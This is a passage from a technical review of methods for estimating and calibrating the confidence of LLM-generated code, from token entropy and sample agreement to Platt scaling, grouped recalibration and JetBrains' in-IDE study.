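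*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) deals with the averaging problem by looking only at the tokens where the model was least sure. For each position it calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ the model could have written next. Entropy is zero when the model gives all its probability to one token, and grows as the probability spreads out. The score for a program is the average of its five highest entropies. In tests of Qwen3-Coder-30B on short exercises in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, this score had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69, while the mean entropy over all tokens had 0.51 to 0.62. Taking only the single most uncertain token worked about as well as taking five, so most of the gain seems to come from not averaging over the whole program.

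The highest entropies still include harmless choices, such as what to call a variable, and comments are an extreme case. When the researchers calculated the score for Qwen3-14B from comments alone, its AUROC was 0.375, which is worse than guessing. Programs with less certain comments were more often correct. The AUROC was 0.716 using code alone and 0.728 using code and comments together.

### Asking the model

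A developer can also show the model its finished code in a new request and ask how likely the code is to be correct. The model either writes out a probability (verbalized confidence) or answers "True" or "False". With a true-or-false answer, the score is the probability the model gave to the token "True". Some probability may go to variants such as "true", so Spiess and colleagues also tried a normalized version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

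Their raw results for GPT-3.5 show how unreliable all of these were. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises. The last row is a deliberately crude comparison in which longer outputs get higher confidence.

| Score | ECE, line completion | Skill, line completion | ECE, HumanEval | Skill, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.63 | −1.70 |
| Mean token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
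| Verbalized confidence | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.37 | −0.47 |
| Probability of "True", normalized | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Length of the output | 0.46 | −0.99 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

On HumanEval, length had the lowest ECE and a better skill score than all but one of the real signals. The probability of "True" had a much lower ECE on repairs of single-line bugs, between 0.02 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and Codex. But its skill score was between −0.01 and 0.05, so it was hardly more useful than stating the base rate.

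Examples in the prompt helped when they were relevant. For each completion, the researchers used a text-search formula to find five similar earlier completions, then added these to the prompt along with whether each had passed its tests. This raised the skill of the normalized score from −0.15 to 0.08, whereas five random examples lowered it to −0.29. The paper emphasizes the improvement after recalibration, from 0 to 0.15. The method requires past completions with known test results, which a team that has just adopted a model won't have.

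A model's verbalized confidence is only loosely related to its token probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The correlation between the two signals was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and verbalized confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when the models could choose not to answer, each signal helped predict which questions they would skip, even after the researchers accounted for the other.

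### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. These may hold information that does not appear in the output. To use this information, researchers collect activations from past outputs known to be correct or incorrect, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Running the probe on a new output takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's weights, and researchers must train a new probe for each model.

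Kumaran and colleagues applied linear probes to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using its activations at the last token before the answer. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in verbalized confidence. Adding either signal to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. So the activations contain more information about the model's confidence than either signal does alone.

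A probe of the model's internal states predicted whether an answer was right slightly less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62. This result may not carry over to code, because a fault in a program is often visible in the text, whereas a model can't work out who won a particular award if it has never seen the answer. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which internal signals correlated strongly with defects in code. Researchers have also trained probes to rate single lines of code.

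### Comparing several answers

If a model gives the same answer every time, the answer is more likely to be right than if it changes from one attempt to the next. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, built a tool called HonestCoder on this idea. It has the model write 20 programs for the same request and compares every pair in four ways:

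- how many short runs of tokens they share
- how many pieces of their syntax trees match (a syntax tree is the grammatical structure of a program)
- how many of the same links they have between variables, where one variable's value comes from another
- how close they are in an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning

The similarity of a pair is a weighted sum of the four measures, with weights tuned on a training set, and the confidence score is the average over all pairs. If the score is below a threshold, HonestCoder abstains and tells the developer that it can't solve the request.

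The researchers tested HonestCoder on Python and Java exercises with four small models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74. Mean token probability reached 0.52 to 0.59. The probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its code was correct reached 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. However, the researchers counted a request as solved if any of five programs passed the tests. HonestCoder's score therefore predicts whether the model can solve the task in a few attempts, while a developer looking at one program needs to know whether that program is correct.

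Text is also a poor guide to whether two programs do the same thing. Ren and colleagues give the example of two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. These can differ only in using `>` instead of `<`, so their text and embeddings are almost the same. Two correct sorting functions, however, can have hardly a line in common.

### Running the answers

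A program's behavior is easier to compare than its text, because anyone can run two programs on the same input and see if the results match, even without knowing the right result.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, run ten programs on ten inputs and group the programs that give identical results throughout. Most earlier methods treated two programs as either agreeing or disagreeing. This one also counts how often they differ. The distance between two groups is the share of inputs on which their results differ, with partial credit for some kinds of crash. Their main score, which they call DSDE, measures how far the other programs are from the one that the developer would see:

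$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c} p_i \, d_{c,i},$$

where $c$ is the group containing the displayed program, $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, and $d_{c,i}$ is the distance between the two groups. Suppose six of the ten programs behave like the displayed one, three differ from it on one input, and one differs on all ten. The score is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.13$. A method that only counted disagreeing programs would give 0.4.

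They tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and counted an output as correct if the displayed program passed all the tests. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model they used, solved 83% of the problems at the first attempt. For that model, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.739 for HonestCoder and 0.687 for semantic entropy, an older method in which a language model judges which answers mean the same thing. The gap was wider for the three weaker models, but the Claude result is the safer comparison because the paper gives identical HonestCoder figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which looks like a copying error.

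DSDE was also faster than HonestCoder, taking about 6 seconds per task compared with 11. With three programs and three inputs, it took about 2 seconds, but the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.783. The inputs were variations on the benchmark's own test inputs, which helped DSDE somewhat. With inputs generated from scratch, as a developer would normally have, the AUROC was 0.787.

*Code Is More Than Text* describes a score that needs only one program. The model writes ten tests, including the expected results, and the score is the share the program passes. The paper combines this with the five-highest-entropies score and a third score, for which the model writes ten step-by-step plans in plain language and software measures how similar they are. Averaged over five open models and four benchmarks, the combination had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best older method.

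Most of the improvement seems to come from the tests. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the combination had an AUROC of 0.748. This fell to 0.617 without the tests, 0.739 without the plans and 0.746 without the entropy score. The tests are also fairly quick, taking 3.1 seconds per problem with Qwen3-14B, compared with 2.3 for the entropy score, 6.6 for the plans and 7.1 for comparing the text of several programs.

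### Code-MUE step by step

Code-MUE, by Ren and colleagues, is the most elaborate of the methods that run code. It turns the behavior of 100 programs into a graph and measures how scattered the graph is.

1. The model writes 100 programs for the same request. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is 1.0, so the model picks each token with the probability it gave it.
2. The tool collects 20 inputs. About half are boundary cases, such as zero, −1 or an empty list, which it selects from the types of the function's arguments. The model writes the others as examples of normal use. It doesn't write any expected results.
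3. Every program runs on every input, with a limit of five seconds. The tool records the value returned, the type of error, or a timeout.
4. For each pair of programs $i$ and $j$, the tool calculates $W_{ij}$, the share of inputs on which they behaved identically. Two timeouts count as a disagreement, because two slow programs might have returned different values in the end. A program with a syntax error agrees with nothing.
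5. The programs are the nodes of the graph, and the values $W_{ij}$ are the strengths of the links between them. The tool divides the table of these values by the number of programs, $N$, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ of the result, which add up to 1. Each large eigenvalue corresponds roughly to a group of programs that behave alike. The uncertainty score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k .$$

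If all 100 programs behave identically, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and $U = 0$. If no two programs agree on any input, all the eigenvalues are 0.01 and $U = 1$. Suppose 80 programs behave one way and 20 another. If the two groups agree on no input, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and $U$ is about 0.11. If the groups agree on 19 of the 20 inputs, $U$ drops to about 0.02.

The researchers tested eight models on four benchmarks. Four were small commercial models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and four were open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the models.

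| Benchmark | Task | Code-MUE | Similarity of text | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | Completing functions | 0.64–0.92 | 0.41–0.85 | 0.45–0.62 |
| MBPP, 200 tasks | Writing functions | 0.79–0.90 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.42–0.60 |
| CodeNet, 200 tasks | Translating between languages | 0.66–0.91 | 0.28–0.49 | 0.33–0.47 |
| QuixBugs, 40 tasks | Fixing bugs | 0.54–0.82 | 0.41–0.90 | 0.41–0.59 |

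Code-MUE beat all the other scores in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Five of the six exceptions were on QuixBugs, which is very small.

These figures need careful reading because a task counted as solved if any of the 100 programs passed. That standard is even looser than HonestCoder's, and it leaves very few unsolved tasks for a good model. With five attempts at each HumanEval task, GPT-4.1-mini solved 97.6% of them on average, so all 100 programs can have failed on at most three of the 164 tasks. Its AUROC of 0.84 therefore depends on three or fewer unsolved tasks.

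The paper's headline result is a rank correlation of −0.987 between uncertainty and success, also for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval. The paper describes success as a yes-or-no outcome for one program, but such a strong correlation suggests that the researchers used the share of the 100 programs that passed. If so, part of the correlation is built in, because correct programs for exercises like these nearly always behave alike, and uncertainty has to be low when 95 of the 100 are correct. The correlation was much weaker for models that got more tasks wrong. It was −0.695 for Mistral 7B, which passed 37% of the HumanEval tasks at the first attempt, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1-mini.

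The paper doesn't compare Code-MUE directly with HonestCoder, although it includes text-similarity and embedding scores that work on the same principle as HonestCoder. It also doesn't include a simpler score that runs the programs and averages their agreement. The researchers correctly argue that an average would miss the difference between one large group with a few outliers and several competing groups. But the results don't show how much that difference matters, and running the code may account for most of Code-MUE's advantage.

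For a developer reviewing one program, DSDE has better evidence than Code-MUE, because He, Sharma and David tested it on the program a developer would review. DSDE also takes less compute. Code-MUE took 55 seconds per task, nearly all of it spent generating the 100 programs. With 25 programs it took 22 seconds, and the AUROC in that test fell only from 0.782 to 0.765. With five programs it took less than 8 seconds, but the AUROC fell to 0.635.

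### When every sample makes the same mistake

Checking whether a model's answers agree can reveal mistakes it makes some of the time, but not a mistake it makes every time. Ren and colleagues found a clear case in HumanEval, where one task asks for the "even digits" between two integers. The only even digits above zero are 2, 4, 6 and 8. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B took the request to mean even numbers, so its programs also returned values such as 10 and 12. The programs agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an uncertainty of 0.0485, but none passed. The researchers think the model had seen many more programs that list even numbers than programs that list even digits.

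In terms of the earlier formula $r \times s$, agreement between samples is mainly evidence about $s$, the chance that the code correctly implements the model's interpretation of the request. It is evidence about $r$, the chance that this interpretation is right, only if the interpretation varies between samples. If half the samples sort customers by first name and half by family name, they disagree on most inputs, and the low confidence is a useful warning. But if every sample sorts by family name, confidence is high even when the user meant first name.

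Other signals from the same model are likely to miss the same error. A model that reads "even digits" as "even numbers" will probably write tests that expect 10 and 12, and plans that all include them. If asked whether the code is correct, it will judge the code by the same reading. A second model helps only if it reads the request differently. The user, however, could spot this error at once from a sample result, such as the program's output for the range 10 to 14.

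This problem may grow as models improve, because a strong model makes fewer random slips and a larger share of its remaining errors might be consistent. The results on LiveCodeBench show little sign of it so far. The AUROC of DSDE was 0.844 for GPT-3.5, which solved 31% of the problems, and 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 83%. But competition problems state precisely what the program must do, so they leave much less room for misreading than everyday requests do. The newest models are also well ahead of any in these studies.

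Correct programs can also produce different outputs. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve external libraries, random numbers and often several acceptable results, DSDE had an AUROC of only 0.668 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.844 on LiveCodeBench. He, Sharma and David had already changed the method to group programs by whether they met the task's conditions, rather than by identical output. Code-MUE has a similar difficulty with slow programs. One HumanEval task is to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1, and a model solved it by checking every number in turn. The logic was right, but the programs timed out when $n$ was large, and the uncertainty was high because Code-MUE treats timeouts as disagreement. This is a reasonable warning that the program is too slow to use, but a developer could mistake it for a sign of faulty logic.

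### When the provider hides token probabilities

Ren and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for Claude 3 Haiku, and they point out that companies often withhold them for commercial models. Without these probabilities, a team can't calculate the mean, product or entropy scores, or read off the probability of "True". It also can't use probes, which need the model's weights.

A team using a closed model can still use every method that works from text. It can ask the model to state its confidence, have it write tests, or generate several programs and compare their text or behavior. HonestCoder also works with a closed model because its embeddings come from a separate open model. The team could also ask the True-or-False question 20 times and use the share of "True" answers to estimate the hidden probability, though this is rougher and more expensive than reading the probability directly.

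Losing token probabilities matters little for whole functions, because methods that run the code have outperformed them in nearly every comparison. It matters more for code completion in an editor, where suggestions have to appear almost immediately, so there is no time to generate and run several alternatives. A fragment of a line also often can't run on its own. *Code Is More Than Text* recommends its entropy score, which needs token probabilities, for this use.

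The remaining methods also tend to produce scores that aren't probabilities. A Code-MUE uncertainty of 0.11 or an average similarity of 0.7 doesn't by itself show what fraction of programs with that score are correct. *Code Is More Than Text* leaves out ECE and the Brier score because its combined score only ranks programs against each other. Before a team can compare such a score with a threshold like 0.75, it has to find out how often past programs with that score were correct.

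## Correcting confidence scores with data on past outcomes

Recalibration uses the outcomes of past code to convert each new confidence score into a probability that the code is correct. It needs outputs that somebody has already judged, and it works only while new outputs resemble those.

### Platt scaling

The most common method, Platt scaling, assumes that the log-odds of being correct change in a straight line with the raw score $s$:

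$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = as + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}} .$$

In one simple case this is exactly right. Suppose the scores of correct outputs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$, the scores of incorrect outputs follow one with mean $\mu_0$, and both have variance $\sigma^2$. If $r$ is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\,s \;-\; \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2\sigma^2} \;+\; \ln\frac{r}{1-r} .$$

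The slope $a$ is therefore $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma^2$, which is larger when the raw score better separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. The other two terms make up $b$, so $b$ depends on the base rate.

Real scores seldom follow neat bell curves, so in practice software looks for the $a$ and $b$ that make the past outcomes most probable. It does this by minimizing

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr].$$

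At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so $\sum p_i = \sum y_i$. The average corrected probability on the data used for fitting therefore equals the share of correct outputs, no matter how bad the raw score is.

Platt scaling corrects the earlier signal C, which gave 0.99 to functions that were right 90% of the time and 0.8 to functions that were right 40% of the time. With $a \approx 13.7$ and $b \approx -11.4$, it maps 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.4, which turns C into the perfectly calibrated signal B. Its skill rises from −0.04 to 0.29, while its AUROC stays at 0.79.

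Two other methods don't use a logistic curve. Histogram binning sorts past outputs into bins of similar scores and replaces each new score with the share of its bin that was correct. Isotonic regression also assigns one probability to each range of scores, but it chooses the ranges from the data and never gives a higher raw score a lower probability. Both methods can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, but they need more data. Spiess and colleagues avoided them because some of their test sets had only a few hundred examples. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had at least 1,600 examples to fit on and found that the choice between the three methods changed ECE by at most 0.03. Temperature scaling, a variant of the logistic method that drops $b$, raised ECE by as much as 0.19.

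### How a useless score comes to look calibrated

Spiess and colleagues fitted each curve on four fifths of the data, used it to correct the scores in the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until every output had a corrected score. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

Skill improved much less. The best result was 0.15, for GPT-3.5's product of token probabilities on HumanEval. Adding similar past completions to the prompt also gave 0.15 on line completion. Without those examples, only the token-probability scores had any skill on line completion, at 0.07 to 0.09. On program repair, no score got above 0.05, a level GPT-3.5's probability of "True" had already reached without correction. Excluding the crude length score, only 19 of the paper's 65 combinations of model, dataset and score reached the German weather service's minimum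 of 0.05 after correction.

The formula for the slope explains how ECE can improve so much more than skill. If correct and incorrect outputs have the same average score ($\mu_1 = \mu_0$), the slope is zero and every output gets the base rate, whatever its raw score. This happened to GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence on line completion, which had an ECE of 0.42 and a skill of −0.92 before correction. Afterward, every line had a confidence of about 33%, so the signal had become another signal A, with an ECE close to zero and a skill of 0.00. The Brier score halved from 0.43 to 0.22, which is what a constant 33% scores.

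With too little data, the fitted curve follows chance patterns in the sample. Spiess and colleagues found that Platt scaling could need more than 64 past outputs before it gave a positive skill score, and results kept improving as the number of outputs rose into the hundreds.

### Using a curve on different code

The same researchers fitted curves on one task and applied them to another. When they transferred curves for GPT-3.5's normalized probability of "True" between two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, average skill fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they fitted a curve to the product of token probabilities on line completion and applied it to the exercises, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

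Two changes made the corrected scores too low. The product shrinks with length, so a value that suggests an error in a line is normal for a function. GPT-3.5 also had a higher pass rate on the exercises (65% and 72%) than on the lines (33%).

A change in the base rate alone is fairly easy to correct, because it affects only the last term of $b$. If the base rate rises from 33% to 72%, $b$ increases by about 1.65, and a team can estimate the new base rate from a modest sample. The team has to fit a new curve if the scores themselves change.

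### Calibration within groups

Even on the kind of work it came from, a single curve can be right on average but wrong for a particular sort of code. Multicalibration asks for more. The stated probability has to match the observed frequency within every group on a chosen list:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p,\; g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every group } g .$$

The groups can overlap, so a long Rust function belongs to both the "long" and "Rust" groups. Exact agreement is impossible with limited data, so the methods allow some error, and more in smaller groups.

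Campos and colleagues grouped code by programming language, length and complexity. They measured complexity by the code's structure or, if the benchmark had difficulty labels, by those labels. Three open models (Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) each wrote ten answers to each of 5,714 tasks from three benchmarks, for a total of 171,420 answers. An answer counted as correct if it passed the tests. The raw confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, including those of the reasoning the model wrote before its code.

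One of their methods, Iterative Grouped Linear Binning, works like this:

1. Round every raw score to a grid of 20 values.
2. For each group and each grid value, take the group's outputs at or below that value, and separately those at or above it. Calculate the average gap between confidence and outcome in each set.
3. Pick the set with the largest squared gap, weighted by the share of the data it contains. Stop if the set is too small to trust.
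4. Fit a two-parameter logistic curve to that set alone and replace the scores in it.
5. Check the Brier score on separate validation data. If it has not improved, discard the change and stop.
6. Otherwise, round the scores to the grid again and return to step 2.

A much simpler method, which Campos and colleagues call LINR, adds a fixed amount to the raw score for each group that an output belongs to. It uses the amounts that minimize the Brier score. This makes the average confidence right in each group, but not necessarily at each confidence level. The table gives the skill scores, except for DeepSeek on LiveCodeBench, where the researchers couldn't reliably extract the code from the model's answers.

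| Benchmark | Model | Raw score | Platt scaling | Fixed amount per group | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
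| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval | DeepSeek | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Both group methods beat the raw score by about 1.1 and Platt scaling by about 0.2, averaged over the eight combinations. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 0.37 over ordinary recalibration, but only two of the eight combinations reach that. The simple method does as well as the iterative one on average, so most teams could start with the simple one.

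The largest gain in the table is the least useful. GPT-OSS failed mainly by producing no runnable code, and 91% of its LiveCodeBench answers that did contain code were correct. A group for very short code probably picks out the empty answers, which a developer can spot without a confidence score. The results for Qwen3-Coder are a fairer test. Among its LiveCodeBench answers that contained code, the iterative method had a skill of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for histogram binning. LiveCodeBench is all in Python, so this gain must come from length and complexity. Its problems also have difficulty labels, which a team's own tasks won't have.

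Grouping by programming language helped more than any other single grouping on McEval, which covers 40 languages. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust code, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome was 0.556 for the raw score and 0.250 after Platt scaling, a typical error of 50 percentage points. The iterative method reduced it to 0.036, or about 19 points. A developer who writes Rust in a mostly Python company has good reason to want this correction, but grouping by language doesn't help a team that uses only one.

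Splitting outputs into groups also leaves less data for each correction. Another method in the study, a grouped version of histogram binning, corrects one bin of one group at a time, and some of those bins hold very few outputs. It did worse than plain Platt scaling in seven of the eight combinations, and its skill on MultiPL-E for GPT-OSS was −1.86.

### Separate curves for code revision

Program repair gave Spiess and colleagues their weakest results after Platt scaling. Lin and colleagues suspected that the raw score was at fault. A model that fixes a bug copies most of the code unchanged and is nearly certain of every token it copies, which hides any doubt about the edit in an average. They tried three scores that concentrate on the uncertain tokens:

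- Minimum token probability is the probability of the single least likely token.
- Lowest-K token probability is the average of the K lowest probabilities. An algorithm sorts the probabilities and sets K at the point where they level off, so K differs between outputs.
- Attention-weighted uncertainty also averages a few tokens, but it favors uncertain tokens that the model drew on heavily when it wrote the rest of the code.

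The study evaluated 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks. The first two were fixing 777 bugs and fixing 1,041 vulnerabilities, all flagged in JavaScript and TypeScript projects by a static analyzer, which looks for faults without running the code. The third was revising 900 code snippets in nine languages to satisfy a reviewer's comment. The study didn't run any tests on the code. Depending on the task, a revision counted as correct if it matched the human version exactly, was closer to the human version than the original code had been, or cleared the analyzer's alarm without setting off another.

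With one Platt curve per task, the corrected average token probabilities for bug fixes all fell into a single bin for five of the 14 models. Minimum token probability did best, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.08 on bug fixes and corrected values that covered five to nine of the ten bins. Lin and colleagues don't report skill scores, but their Brier scores and success rates imply values of roughly 0.05 to 0.3 for exact matches, compared with the 0.05 that Spiess and colleagues found for repair.

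That success doesn't extend to the definition of correctness closest to working code, which required a vulnerability fix to stop the analyzer's alarm. Under that definition, the Brier scores for minimum token probability imply a skill of about zero. Minimum token probability seems to predict whether a model's code will match the human's, which is also what raw token probabilities predicted best in earlier work.

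The second idea was to fit different curves to different kinds of revision. Another model turns each request and its revision into an embedding, and software reduces this to 20 numbers and adds the raw confidence score. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples, and each cluster gets its own Platt curve. A new revision uses the curve of the nearest cluster. If it resembles none of the clusters, it gets either the general curve or no correction.

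On bug fixes, these local curves lowered the ECE of minimum token probability by at most 0.05. They made a bigger difference for reviewers' comments, where a single curve had left many models with an ECE around 0.2. When "correct" was defined as "closer to the human version", ECE fell for 12 of the 14 models, and for DeepSeek-LLM-67B it fell from 0.24 to 0.08. The review comments used for fitting differed from those in the test, and in nearly all cases the best setting left unfamiliar revisions uncorrected, so part of the gain comes from not applying a curve to code it doesn't suit.

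These gains are probably overstated. The search covered 60 combinations of settings for each case, and Lin and colleagues appear to have picked the best one using outcomes from the test set. With 60 attempts, an improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be luck, though one of 0.16 could not. For reviewers' comments, they found that the outcomes of 20% to 40% of the test examples were enough to find good settings, but a team would still have to judge 180 to 360 revisions first.

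Local curves also raised the highest reliable confidence score. For bug fixes by CodeLlama-70B, the corrected averages never went above 0.44 when only an exact match counted as correct, while the new scores with local curves were reliable up to 0.73. A developer who skips review only above 0.75, as in the earlier example, would still have to review nearly everything.

### 24.8 million completions at JetBrains

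All of these results come from benchmarks. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration on completions that users of JetBrains code editors saw while they worked.

To get outcomes for fitting a Platt curve, the researchers hid a few lines in each of 20,039 examples of Java, Python and Kotlin code and had Mellum-4B, a small JetBrains model, fill the gaps. They measured the outcome as the similarity between the model's text and the hidden lines, and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the raw score. They then applied the curve to logs of 24,767,961 completions that the editors had shown on 759,983 devices between January and July 2025. Developers had accepted 26% of these completions.

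The researchers also fitted curves for individual developers. Each developer started with the general curve. The researchers scored the curve on a batch of that developer's completions, updated it with what the developer had accepted, and moved on to the next batch. Another version kept a separate curve for each project a developer worked on.

| Correction | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
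| None | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| One curve for everyone | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| One curve per person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| One curve per person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The general curve removed more than two thirds of the calibration error, but the result was still slightly worse than stating 26% for every completion. Separate curves for each language raised skill for Python from −0.018 to −0.005 but lowered it for Java and Kotlin.

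Only personal curves had positive skill, and their average was very small, at 0.020. Skill was 0.009 for the least active developers and 0.024 for the most active. The standard deviation across developers was 0.107, five times the average, so the personal curve was probably worse than a constant prediction for a large minority of them. Also splitting the data by project made the results worse where data was scarce, with a skill of −0.040 for the least active developer-project combinations.

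Koohestani and colleagues presented the study at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. The conference abstract reports the same 24 million interactions and no revised figures. Its conclusion is slightly softer than the preprint's, stating that the general curve does not "consistently" improve the usefulness of confidence rather than that it does not do so "on average".

The general curve would reduce the average error in a new user's confidence scores from 30 percentage points to nine, according to figures from Koohestani and colleagues. These figures support using the general curve until a developer has enough history for a personal one, although the researchers suggest leaving scores uncorrected until then. Correction makes no difference if the tool only uses the scores to rank completions and nobody sees them.

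### Why the skill was so low

The weak result could come from the curve, the raw score or the use of acceptance as the outcome.

The curve explains some of the low skill. The researchers fitted it to similarity with hidden code but judged it on acceptance, which is a different event. Its remaining ECE was 0.092. Because an average squared gap can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, this mismatch added at least $0.092^2 \approx 0.0085$ to the Brier score, which lowered skill by at least about 0.044. A curve that matched acceptance perfectly would have had a skill of at least 0.03. A much higher skill seems unlikely, because the personal curves were fitted directly to acceptance and reached only 0.020.

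Acceptance is probably a bigger problem. The personal curves had an average Brier score of 0.166, and their skill of 0.020 implies that always stating each person's own acceptance rate would score about 0.169. Stating 26% for everyone scores 0.192. The comparison is rough because the personal figures are averages over people, but it suggests that knowing who the developer is helps several times as much as knowing how confident the model was. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a tool built on this idea. The tool decides whether to show a suggestion using only the developer's recent behavior in the editor, not the prompt or the model's confidence, and the paper reports that suggestions then fit developers' intentions better.

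The raw score is also weak. When Spiess and colleagues used test results as the outcome for line completion, average token probability reached a skill of only 0.07 to 0.09. The improvement over 0.020 is further evidence against using acceptance as a label, but a score this weak still limits how well any curve can do. JetBrains logged each token's probability, so the researchers could have tried the minimum instead of the mean.

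The hidden-code examples should show how good the score is, because developers' habits don't affect them. But the paper gives a skill of −0.698 for the corrected score on those examples, which can't be right as it stands. Platt scaling can choose a constant as its curve, so on data like that used for fitting, the corrected score shouldn't do much worse than a constant. The researchers may have scored the curve and the baseline against different versions of the outcome.

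Most of the problem therefore seems to come from the score and the label. Running tests on a sample of accepted and rejected completions would help to show how much each contributes.

### Training a model to be calibrated

A company that trains its own model can try to make the stated confidence accurate from the start. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models write an answer together with a confidence $q$, and trained them with the reward

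$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The first term rewards being right and the second is the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q = p$. That reward is then $p^2$, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

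Their experiments used factual questions and mathematics, so they don't show how well this works for code. Code seems a natural candidate because tests can supply $y$ automatically, but the model would then learn to predict test results, which can miss bugs. The closest work on code trains a separate model to judge whether a program is correct. Campos and colleagues warn that such models may overfit because they learn from small collections of known bugs.

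### New models and old outcomes

A curve describes one model, and vendors may replace a model after a few months. JetBrains collected about 137,000 outcomes a day, so it could fit a new general curve almost immediately. But the logs contain an average of only 33 completions per device over six months, about half of the 64 that Spiess and colleagues sometimes needed to get any skill. Most developers would not have a useful personal curve before the next model arrived, although the heaviest users would.

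The delay also depends on the type of outcome. Test results arrive in minutes, a merge decision may take days, and a fault in production may take months to appear. By the time a team knows how often a model's patches caused failures in production, it may have stopped using that model.

One way around this is to keep old tasks and run each new model on them. JetBrains did something similar when it hid lines of existing code, and a team with good tests could rerun its old tasks overnight. The reruns show whether the new model's code passes the tests, but not whether developers would accept it or maintainers would merge it. The new model may also have seen the old solutions during training, which would make its success rate look too high. If the new model is better on all kinds of tasks, adjusting $b$ for its higher base rate may be enough for a while, but the team still has to check that its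 scores otherwise behave like the old model's.

### Outcomes for code that nobody checked

Outcome data also leaves out a lot of code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes how JetBrains filters its cloud-based completions. Users see only about a third of the completions that still fit their code once the model has generated them, and they accept about 30% of those. JetBrains therefore doesn't know whether users would have accepted the other two thirds. A curve fitted to the completions users saw gives little information about the ones the filter held back, and it would no longer match what users see if JetBrains loosened the filter.

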